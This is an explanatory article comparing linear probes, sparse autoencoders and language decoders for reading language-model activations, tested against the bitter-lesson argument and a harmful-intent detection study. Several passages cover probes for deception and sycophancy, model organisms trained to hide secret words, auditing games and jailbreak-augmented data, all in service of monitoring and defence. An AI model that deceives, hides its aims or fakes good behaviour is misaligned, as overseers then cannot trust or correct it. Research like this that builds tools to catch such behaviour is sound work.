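# Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and language decoders compared on practical tasks

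## How probes, sparse autoencoders and language decoders read activations

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, computes long lists of numbers called activations as it turns a prompt into a reply. No one can interpret activations just by looking at them, but they may contain information that the reply leaves out, such as a secret that developers trained the model not to reveal.

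Researchers try to extract information from activations with three kinds of tools. A linear probe is a small classifier that detects one concept, chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A language decoder is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in words. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers began to compare these tools on the same practical tasks, partly to test the bitter-lesson prediction that general decoders trained at scale will beat methods built on human assumptions about what activations look like.

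One example can illustrate all three methods. Suppose a user types, "Write a program that copies the passwords saved in someone's browser and sends them to me," and an observer has to judge from the activations alone whether the request is harmful. This can be difficult because, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, harmful requests about hacking closely resemble the valuable and common requests of people who defend computer systems.

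### What an activation is

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ for an input $x$ as

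$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k(x))\Big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial token vectors, and $h'_k$ is the stream just after layer $k$'s attention module has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step that does not matter here. Below, "activation" means the value of this sum for one token at one layer.

Information flows only from left to right, so the activation at the word "passwords" contains nothing about where the program should send them, while the activation at the last token can include information from the whole request. Activations in early layers mostly reflect the input words, and those in later layers increasingly reflect the output, so most of the methods below use layers near the middle.

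A single number in an activation vector rarely stands for one concept, such as "harmful", because each position usually responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes many concepts as directions, and the further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Linear probes and SAEs both rely on this hypothesis.

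### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per number and $b$ is a constant. Statisticians know this as logistic regression. To fit it, a researcher collects prompts, labels each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

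$$-\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is the label. If the probe gives the password request a probability of 0.9, the loss for that prompt is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The language model itself does not change at any point. In use, the operator picks a threshold and acts on every prompt that scores above it. The extra cost is tiny, since the model has to compute its activations anyway in order to reply.

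The difference of means is even simpler than logistic regression. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the resulting vector as $w$, with no optimisation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the two methods.

What a probe learns depends on its labelled examples, and it can learn something other than what the labels mean. If every harmful prompt in the training set mentions passwords and no harmless one does, a "harmful" direction and a "passwords" direction fit the labels equally well. A probe that learns the "passwords" direction will score well on similar data but wrongly flag a user who has forgotten her password. A feature that matches the label in the training data without being what the label means is called a spurious correlation, and much of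 the work in probing is designing data that rule these out. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio pair two conversations in which the assistant's words are identical and only the opening instruction differs, "honest" in one and "deceptive" in the other. They train the probe only on the assistant's words, because the text of the instruction would reveal the label. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, 29% of their negative examples show the assistant agreeing with a user who is right, so a probe that only detects agreement gets those wrong.

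Barez and colleagues describe another check, called the control task. The researcher gives the same inputs random labels, trains a second probe on them and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's. If little remains, the original score reflected the probe's capacity to memorise. Passing this check shows only that the activation contains the information, which the model may never use to produce its answer. This limitation hardly matters for a monitor that has to catch dangerous prompts, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour.

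#### From token scores to a prompt score

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n$ activations at each layer, and the probe needs to arrive at one verdict. Researchers call this step pooling. The simplest choice is to use the last token only. Another is to score every token and take the mean, which gives the form that Kramár and colleagues use as their linear baseline:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j$$

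Averaging can miss a short passage in a long input. If the password request takes up 20 tokens in the middle of a 10,000-token file of ordinary code, and the probe scores each of those tokens at +5 and every other token at −1, the mean is −0.99, which is almost what a harmless file would get. Taking the highest token score instead gives +5, but then one odd token in a harmless file can set off an alarm.

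Several schemes lie in between. An exponential moving average blends each token's score with the running score before it, half and half in the version that Kramár and colleagues test, and then takes the highest value reached. A rolling mean averages over short windows, for instance of ten tokens, and keeps the best window. An attention probe learns a second vector $q$, which determines how much each token counts:

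$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top h_i)}, \qquad f = \sum_j \alpha_j\, w^\top h_j$$

Kramár and colleagues also put a small neural network between the activations and the pooling step in many of their probes, so these probes are not strictly linear.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for something that researchers have already chosen to look for. Researchers developed SAEs for cases where they don't know what to look for. Training an SAE means finding a very large set of directions, on the assumption that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them and that the directions correspond to concepts.

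An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

ReLU, a standard choice of nonlinearity, replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. The loss has two terms, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

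$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the latents' absolute values times a constant $\lambda$, pushes most latents to zero. This sum replaces the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Training could lower the penalty without switching any latents off, by shrinking every latent and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate. To prevent this, designers usually fix the columns at length one.

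The penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active, a side effect called shrinkage. Newer variants avoid this by imposing sparsity directly. A top-$k$ SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each latent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses published SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. In one of the 131,000-latent SAEs, roughly 114 latents are active on an average token. As a made-up example, the output at the last token of the password request might consist of a latent for login credentials at strength 7, one for malicious software at 4, one for requests for code at 3, and a hundred or so weaker ones.

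#### How latents get their labels

The SAE produces only numbered entries. The words "login credentials" come from a separate step, in which a second language model reads passages that activate the latent and guesses what they have in common. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a typical procedure for crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that can be trained on two models together. The researchers sorted each latent's active passages into thirds by activation strength and showed ten from each third to Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the explanation.

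They then scored each explanation by whether it helped to tell fresh active passages from inactive ones. They chose inactive passages close in meaning to the active ones, which makes the test stricter. For example, the label "passwords" would pass easily against random text, but it passes against other passages about computer accounts only if it is accurate.

A latent's label is a guess based on a sample of its behaviour. Barez and colleagues also list flaws in the dictionary itself: latents that never activate, latents that duplicate one another, and feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. An SAE might have separate latents for malware, phishing and bomb-making but none for harmful requests in general.

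#### SAE probes

An SAE probe joins the dictionary to the labelled data of an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues build theirs in three steps. They run the labelled prompts through the model and pass the last-token activations through the SAE. For each latent $i$ they compute its average value over the positive prompts, $m_i^{+}$, and over the negative prompts, $m_i^{-}$. They then rank the latents by the gap

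$$d_i = \big|\,m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}\,\big|$$

and keep the $k$ latents with the largest gap. On those they fit a logistic regression, with a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero. They use $k=16$ where they want a probe that a person can inspect and $k=128$ where they want performance.

A detector that uses a handful of meaningful latents is meant to be less likely to learn spurious correlations than one that uses thousands of raw activation values, particularly when labelled examples are scarce. The latents' labels also let a reader check what the detector relies on. In a classifier for sentences containing the phrase "living room", one of the top eight latents was labelled as mentions of living rooms, but another was labelled as objects and materials for scientific experiments. The weights of an ordinary probe would not show such a spurious correlation.

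### Language decoders without training

A probe outputs a number, and an SAE outputs a list of active features. Language models turn internal vectors into text whenever they reply, and two methods from 2024 use this ability to read activations without any additional training.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one run of a model and patches it into another run, on a different prompt designed to make the model spell out what the activation holds. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which encourages the model to repeat whatever comes next. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation at the question mark with the activation under study. The model then completes the pattern with a word for the patched activation. Other prompts are designed to draw out more information, such as facts about the patched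 item.

In their notation, the activation comes from position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of a source prompt, and the experimenter chooses a target prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$ in it, a target model and a mapping $f$. The patch is the replacement

$$\bar{h}^{\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell}_{i})$$

The target model is often the model under study, with $f$ leaving the activation unchanged, but it can also be a larger model if $f$ translates activations between the two. For the password request, one could patch the last token's activation into a prompt that asks for a description of the message. The new prompt doesn't contain the original words, so information from them can enter only through the patch. But the target model can add its own knowledge in the layers after the patch, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation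 with the help of those layers.

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses the same method with a simpler prompt. The prompt asks the model to repeat or summarise a message, with a placeholder where the message would normally be. The activation replaces the placeholder at an early layer, the third in most of the paper's experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, and the model writes its summary.

Once a model has begun a sentence, it tends to add words that follow from its own earlier output rather than from the activation. Given an activation that holds only "Mount Everest", it may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each output word by subtracting its probability without the activation from its probability with it, given the same preceding words. "Everest" gets a high score, while "attraction" gets a low one because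 the earlier words make it likely even without the activation.

Both methods give the model a kind of input it was not trained on. An activation from a middle layer is very different from what the model normally receives at the position of an ordinary word, and Barez and colleagues note that this mismatch can distort the output or lose part of the content. Training the decoder to read activations addresses the problem.

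### LatentQA and activation oracles

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, treated reading activations as a supervised task, modelled on training language models to answer questions about images. They fine-tuned a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. Nobody can look up the right answer in an activation, so they gave the target model a control prompt with a known instruction, for instance to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply. Another language model wrote the control prompts and matching questions and answers, including questions about how the assistant crafts its responses. Some training examples use activations from the instruction itself. Others use only activations from the later conversation, so the decoder has to infer the instruction from its effect on them.

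A decoder trained on a dataset about instructions learns to answer questions about instructions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training in the hope of producing a decoder that can answer any question, which they called an activation oracle (AO). They gave the decoder activations directly and trained it on a mix of three tasks, with about a million examples in total. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) instead puts a frozen encoder of sparse concepts between the activation and the question-answering model.

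The system-prompt task supplies 64,000 examples from the data of Pan and colleagues. The classification task supplies 336,000 yes-or-no questions, made from seven existing datasets, about things such as the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the tense of a verb. The remaining 600,000 examples come from context prediction, in which the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to produce the tokens just before or just after it. Those tokens are already in the text, so context prediction needs no labels and the number of examples is limited only by the supply of text.

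None of the three tasks is about harmful requests. To use an oracle on the password request, an investigator would collect the activations at, say, half the model's depth and write a prompt that gives the layer number, one question mark per activation as a placeholder, and then the question: "Is the user asking for help with a crime?" The activations enter after the oracle's second layer, according to the formula

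$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\cdot\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation already present at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the one under study. The fraction reduces $v_i$ to length one and the factor in front stretches it to the length of $h_i$. If $h_i$ has length 50 and $v_i$ length 400, then $v_i$ shrinks to an eighth of its size before the addition. This norm matching lets one oracle handle activations from different layers, and even differences between two activations, without separate calibration. It also discards the activation's length, which a linear probe's score does depend on. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector instead of overwriting $h_i$, as Pan and colleagues had done, because under replacement the activations at the placeholders grew enormously during training, by a factor of 100,000 in the worst case.

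The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. The trained oracle can also read activations from fine-tuned versions of the target model without further training.

The design has two weaknesses. The first is that the oracle isn't trained to express doubt, so it tends to answer even when it is guessing. The second is text inversion, in which the decoder recovers the input text from the activations and then answers from that text. An oracle that reconstructs "copies the passwords saved in someone's browser" will correctly call the request harmful without revealing anything about how the target model represents it. Karvonen and colleagues try to limit this in the classification task by using single activations two-thirds of the time, since many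 of the questions can be answered by inversion when the oracle has a full sequence. Context prediction, however, comes close to training the oracle to do inversion. A convincing test of an oracle must therefore require information that the input text does not contain.

### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, and an investigator needs to know what to ask it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which removes both requirements. An NLA is structured broadly like an SAE, but it uses a passage of text instead of a list of latents.

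It consists of two language models, both made from the target model. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor (AR), a copy of the target cut off at the layer under study, receives only the description and computes from it an estimate of the original activation. The loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

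$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is the written description. The reasoning is that if the description is enough to rebuild the activation, it must contain most of the information in the activation.

Two fresh copies of the model cannot start from this loss, because the verbalizer at first produces nonsense. For a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list what a language model would be attending to where each text breaks off. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. They then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. For each activation it samples descriptions, the reward for each description is the negative of its reconstruction error, and training makes descriptions with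 higher rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

Progress shows up in the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished NLAs 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what the constant guess would give.

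FVE measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description, not whether a person can understand or believe the description. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while FVE kept rising. Finished NLAs also confabulate. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the description may include a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme is usually right even when such details are wrong. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated claims.

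For the password request, an NLA would return a few short paragraphs describing what the activation appears to contain, and the observer would check whether they mention theft or malice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard an unprompted mention as stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle, because the question put to the oracle already suggests a plausible answer. However, the observer can't direct an NLA to a specific question. If the description never mentions malice, the activation may contain nothing of the kind, or other content may have been more useful for the reconstruction. An NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it generates around 500 words or word-pieces for every activation.

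### What each tool needs and returns

The training compute figures below come from Karvonen et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. The NLA figure covers only the reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B, which took a day and a half on 16 processors.

| Tool | Labels | Target concept known in advance | Training compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, for the one concept | Yes | Very small | A score |
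| SAE | None | No | One large run per layer | A list of active latents |
| SAE probe | Yes, for the one concept | Yes | Very small once an SAE exists | A score, with the latents behind it |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | None | No | None | Text |
| Activation oracle | Question–answer pairs on general topics | Only when the user poses the question | 10 H100-hours (8B model), 90 H200-hours (70B model) | Text answering a question |
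| NLA | None by hand; model-written summaries to start | No | About 576 H100-hours (27B model) | Text describing the activation |

### Terms used in the tests

Tests of detectors usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it is convenient for comparing tools that score on different scales, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold for an alarm. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case if one prompt in 10,000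 is harmful and the threshold lets 1% of harmless prompts set off the alarm.

A tool is used out of distribution when it is applied to something different in kind from its training data. The inputs can differ, as when Bajwa and Poesio train a probe on synthetic single messages and test it on real multi-turn conversations. The question can differ, as when someone asks an oracle trained on sentiment and verb tense about criminal intent. The model being read can also differ, as when an oracle trained on one model reads a fine-tuned version of it. A claim that a tool "generalizes" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these changed.

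For many safety questions nobody knows the true answer, so researchers can't check whether a tool's output is right. They therefore test tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or secret. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, use models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. In an auditing game, people or AI agents try to discover the flaw or secret planted in such a model. Black-box investigators may use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box investigators may also examine its internals with any of the tools described above.

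The main measure in such a game is uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it. If an agent finds the planted flaw in 30 of 100 models by talking to them and in 45 when it also has an SAE, the uplift is 15 percentage points. An accurate tool can still provide no uplift if the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model.

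## What the bitter lesson predicts about these tools

The bitter-lesson prediction is named after *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had outperformed methods built on researchers' knowledge of the subject.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write human understanding of chess into their programs. The same thing happened in Go two decades later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and simple shapes.

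Sutton attributes this history to the falling price of computation. Researchers plan around the fixed amount of computing power they will have during one project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways they can improve a system. This helps at first, but progress later levels off, and the added knowledge can get in the way of methods that could use far more computation. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering structure, chiefly search and learning, and leave out what they have already discovered themselves.

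### From games to activations

Interpretability researchers build in human assumptions when they decide beforehand what the contents of an activation look like, or write out how an AI agent should investigate them. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, from the research organisation Transluce, proposes replacing such steps with training. The researchers look for a task that has a checkable answer and that a system can do well only if it has learned something about the internals of the model under study, then train a system on that task with a large amount of data. One candidate task is to switch off neurons that match a description of a behaviour, with a reward for changing that behaviour and a penalty for disturbing others.

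Transluce's researchers favour end-to-end interpretability partly because they think it fits the bitter lesson. They train an encoder and a decoder together on a prediction task that needs no human labels. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads 32 tokens of web text. For each of the last 16 tokens, the encoder reads the model's activation and picks 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder receives only those concepts and tries to predict the next 16 tokens of the text. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions, such as what the model has assumed about a user.

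Activation oracles follow the same reasoning. Developers train language models on every task they can think of, and Karvonen and colleagues want to train oracles on questions about activations in the same way. When they announced the method, they called it the "bitter-lesson-pilled" approach.

A weak point in the comparison with chess is that winning is exactly what the designers of a chess program care about, whereas a decoder's training score is only a proxy for a true account of the model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* argues that competence at a checkable task implies understanding, but that follows only if the system has no other way to succeed, and it can often succeed by text inversion instead. For NLAs, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reconstruction loss rewards a description for containing enough information but does not penalise false additions that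 leave the reconstruction unchanged. The researchers reversed individual claims in NLA descriptions to test whether the reconstruction depended on them, and detected dependence for only about 2% of the salient specific claims. More computation makes a decoder better at its training task, but whether it also makes the decoder more truthful depends on which task people choose.

An interpretability tool must also produce something people can understand, which the chess programs didn't have to do. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are too complex for simple descriptions, but his advice is about what to build into AI systems. A tool for describing those contents has to simplify somewhere, and the researchers at Transluce do this by using a list of 16 concepts. They chose sparse linear concepts because a person can inspect a short list, and they do not claim the model's real structure is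 linear.

### Which side are sparse autoencoders on?

The bitter lesson favours learning and scale, so it is an odd argument to make against SAEs. They learn their dictionaries from unlabelled data, and developers can make them larger when more computation is available. Anthropic (2024) described scaling them as a major priority of its interpretability team, after early work on a single-layer model. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, calls scaling the one thing AI labs are really good at. It also notes that SAEs have an advantage over linear probes because developers train the dictionary once per model and can then, with little computation, search it for anything, including things nobody expected to find.

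In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, an interpretability company that works with SAEs, claims to be on the "right side of the Bitter Lesson". Strictly, the claim is about a plan to steer a model's training by selecting what it learns from each example. But SAE latents provide the options to select from in the essay's example, where a model learns from a piece of text both to do arithmetic and to talk like a pirate, and the developers want only the arithmetic. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, compared unsupervised interpretability to the early days of language models, when general pretraining did worse than purpose-built systems before overtaking them.

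Even so, SAE designers fix several things by hand before training starts. The first is linearity, which *Methodological disaster zone* describes as part of the guiding intuition behind SAEs. In the interview, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, calls linearity a fairly strong hypothesis.

McGrath's example of where linearity fails is a concept that lies on a ring. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. One number, the angle, describes the point completely. An SAE with $n$ latents spaced evenly around the circle, and only one active at a time, has its worst squared error halfway between two neighbouring latents:

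$$\text{worst error} = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

With 7 latents this is about 0.19, and with 70 it is about 0.002. It never reaches zero, so this single concept can use up any number of latents and any amount of computation. A developer would see the reconstruction keep improving and get no sign that the dictionary has the wrong form.

Sparsity is also something researchers impose rather than learn from the model. It can reward feature absorption. In another of McGrath's examples, an SAE learns one latent for words starting with "a" except "aardvark" and another for "aardvark", because fewer latents are then active at once. The dictionary's size also stays fixed throughout training, and its output is an unordered set, so a list containing "user", "assistant" and "threat" doesn't show who is threatening whom.

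*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) finds that different SAE designs suit different arrangements of concepts, and that SAEs fail to recover concepts whose arrangement breaks their assumptions. This counts against defending linearity and sparsity as harmless built-in structure, like the convolution and certain invariances that Sutton notes modern vision networks still use. (Convolution applies the same filter at every position in an image.) The researchers then designed an SAE for two properties that earlier designs neglected, and it uncovered concepts that had been hidden before. This is a real improvement, but it came from building in more human knowledge about activations, which Sutton warns against.

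*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, proposes different ways to develop SAEs. One is to find a better theory of how models represent concepts, for instance as points between archetypes instead of directions, and build SAEs on that theory. Another is to let reinforcement learning choose which latents to use. The bitter lesson favours only the second proposal.

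*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues against treating studying models and scaling them as opposites. Its example is the way language models keep track of word order. Researchers studied where the original scheme failed and found schemes that scaled better, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling the original scheme alone would not have been enough. On this view, diagnosing what is wrong with SAEs could lead to a more general method without adding another human assumption.

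SAEs seem to learn the content of their dictionaries from data, but their designers choose the form. A plateau in reconstruction as SAEs scale would suggest that this form is a serious handicap. McGrath thinks there may be one, citing a scaling analysis in which reconstruction was projected to level off before it was complete, though the missing part could be noise that the model never uses. He also doubts that anyone could yet spend a million dollars productively on one interpretability training run. By Sutton's standard, that counts heavily against the algorithms available at the time of the interview, regardless of their general approach.

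### What probes and decoders assume

A linear probe is also learned, but it detects only one concept and takes little compute to train. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, it has only 4,097 parameters, so extra computation soon stops helping. If a probe beats an SAE at detecting harmful requests, the result suggests that labelled examples of a concept are more useful than a general dictionary for finding that concept. The comparison doesn't test the assumption of linearity, which both tools share, and it provides little evidence about decoders, which weren't included.

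Decoders assume less about the geometry of activations, but they still depend on human input. The clearest case is the NLA, which replaces the dictionary with ordinary English, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. English is far more flexible than a list of latents and can express relations such as who threatens whom. But people developed it for their own purposes, and it may have no good description for some of what a model computes.

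Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, doubts that language can have a true bitter-lesson solution. A program can generate unlimited games of Go by playing itself, but facts and linguistic patterns have to keep coming from people. Her argument is about language models in general, but it also applies to decoders, which start as language models and learn to interpret activations partly from questions that people or other models wrote. Karvonen and colleagues chose the oracle's three training tasks by hand and regard their datasets as still small and limited in scope. Only context prediction comes close to Go's unlimited supply of data, because it takes its answers from the text itself.

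Human choices constrain both SAEs and decoders, but to different degrees. People fix the form of every answer an SAE gives. For a decoder, they choose the training tasks and have it answer in a human language. Those who expect decoders to win are betting that the decoder's constraints will limit it less as training grows.

### Four predictions

Applied to the tools in this comparison, the argument yields four separate predictions:

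1. Trained decoders beat SAEs on practical tasks.
2. One general decoder comes to match tools built for a single task.
3. Decoders improve steadily with more varied data and more computation.
4. The gains carry over to tasks unlike the training data.

Evidence could support some of these and refute others. But Sutton's argument is about the long run, and he expects methods built on human knowledge to do better in the short run. Decoders could therefore lose in 2026 without contradicting him, and SAEs could lose without contradicting Balsam's view that unsupervised methods look worse until they look better. If both sides can always appeal to future results, no test can settle the dispute, so the direction of change matters as well as the current ranking.

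To test whether decoders beat SAEs (prediction 1), an experimenter should give both tools activations from the same model and the same investigator, and count correct conclusions. A consistent lead for decoders would support the prediction. SAEs matching or beating decoders would count against it, particularly if both had equal training budgets. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of than to acting on known ones. On that view, an open-ended search for a planted flaw is a fairer test than classification, which misses their main strength. An SAE can also lose because the right latent was active but badly labelled, in which case better labels could reverse the result without any change to the SAE. McGrath calls the current way of labelling latents a little primitive, since he would also change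 a latent's strength and watch what the model does. If a language model that only reads the prompt does as well as the decoder, the decoder may have won by text inversion.

The natural baseline for testing whether general tools match specialised ones (prediction 2) is a linear probe trained on labelled examples of the same concept. The prediction gains support if an oracle equals the probe when asked an ordinary question, without training on that concept. It would count against the prediction if the gap stayed the same size as decoders grew, or if a decoder caught up only after training on the task, since it would then be a specialised tool itself. The result can depend on how many labels the probe gets. A decoder that beats a probe trained on ten examples is useful where examples are rare, but that doesn't show it would match one trained on ten thousand. Hidden tuning can also affect the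 result. Karvonen and colleagues don't adapt their oracle to each task, but in their tests on models with secrets they wrote two versions of each question and used validation data to pick the better one.

Testing for steady improvement (prediction 3) requires a series of decoders that differ only in their training. They should be scored on practical tasks, because explanations can get worse while training loss falls, as happened with the NLAs that drifted into gibberish. A new dataset usually adds both examples and variety, so a good experiment separates the two. Karvonen and colleagues do this by comparing 400,000 examples from two kinds of task with 400,000 examples from three. The prediction would gain support if scores kept rising across the series. An early plateau would count against it and would suggest that decoders have their own built-in limit, perhaps in the training objective.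 The most direct way to test whether human assumptions cause a plateau is to train the same decoder on the same data with and without a sparse dictionary in front of it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* includes such a comparison.

Transfer to unfamiliar tasks (prediction 4) goes beyond anything in Sutton's examples. A chess program only has to play chess, but an interpretability tool is most valuable where nobody has the right answers to train on, as with a model that may be hiding its aims. Karvonen and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing decoders only on new examples of their training tasks, such as SAE latents or user attributes held back from training. Success on those tests would not support this prediction. Better evidence would be a decoder that, with more general training, gets better at recovering facts that are absent from the input text and that the target model learned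 only through later fine-tuning. Even that result might not carry over to ordinary models, because model organisms usually differ from their originals in a few narrow ways, whereas commercial training changes a model in many ways at once. If decoders improve only on their training tasks, they will work best on problems for which researchers already have labelled answers, and a probe could solve many of those with a tiny fraction of the compute.

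## Detecting harmful intent: a controlled classification test

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well linear probes and SAEs could detect from a model's activations whether a user wants help with something harmful. A plain linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. Probes built on SAE latents did worse, and the team decided to put less of its research into SAEs.

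### Why the team chose this task

Smith and colleagues had invested heavily in SAEs but could not check an SAE's dictionary directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

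The researchers didn't expect SAEs to outperform linear probes on prompts like those in the training data, because a linear probe learns from labelled examples of that kind. They thought SAEs had a better chance on unfamiliar prompts, because they expected a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE latents, to be less affected by spurious correlations than a dense probe, which uses every number in the activation.

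### The data and the model

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for chatbots. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (wording meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse) to some of the harmful prompts. The team also put some potentially harmful texts inside instructions that made them harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The team labelled each prompt by the user's intent, so a jailbroken request counted as harmful whether or not the model would comply, and a request to count the words in a dangerous question counted as harmless.

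For the out-of-distribution set, the team changed the datasets and the alterations. It combined AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, with internal chat data and prompts that models often refuse by mistake because they sound toxic. Two new jailbreaks replaced the four used in training, and two new harmless instructions replaced the old ones. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 from the same sources, and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850.

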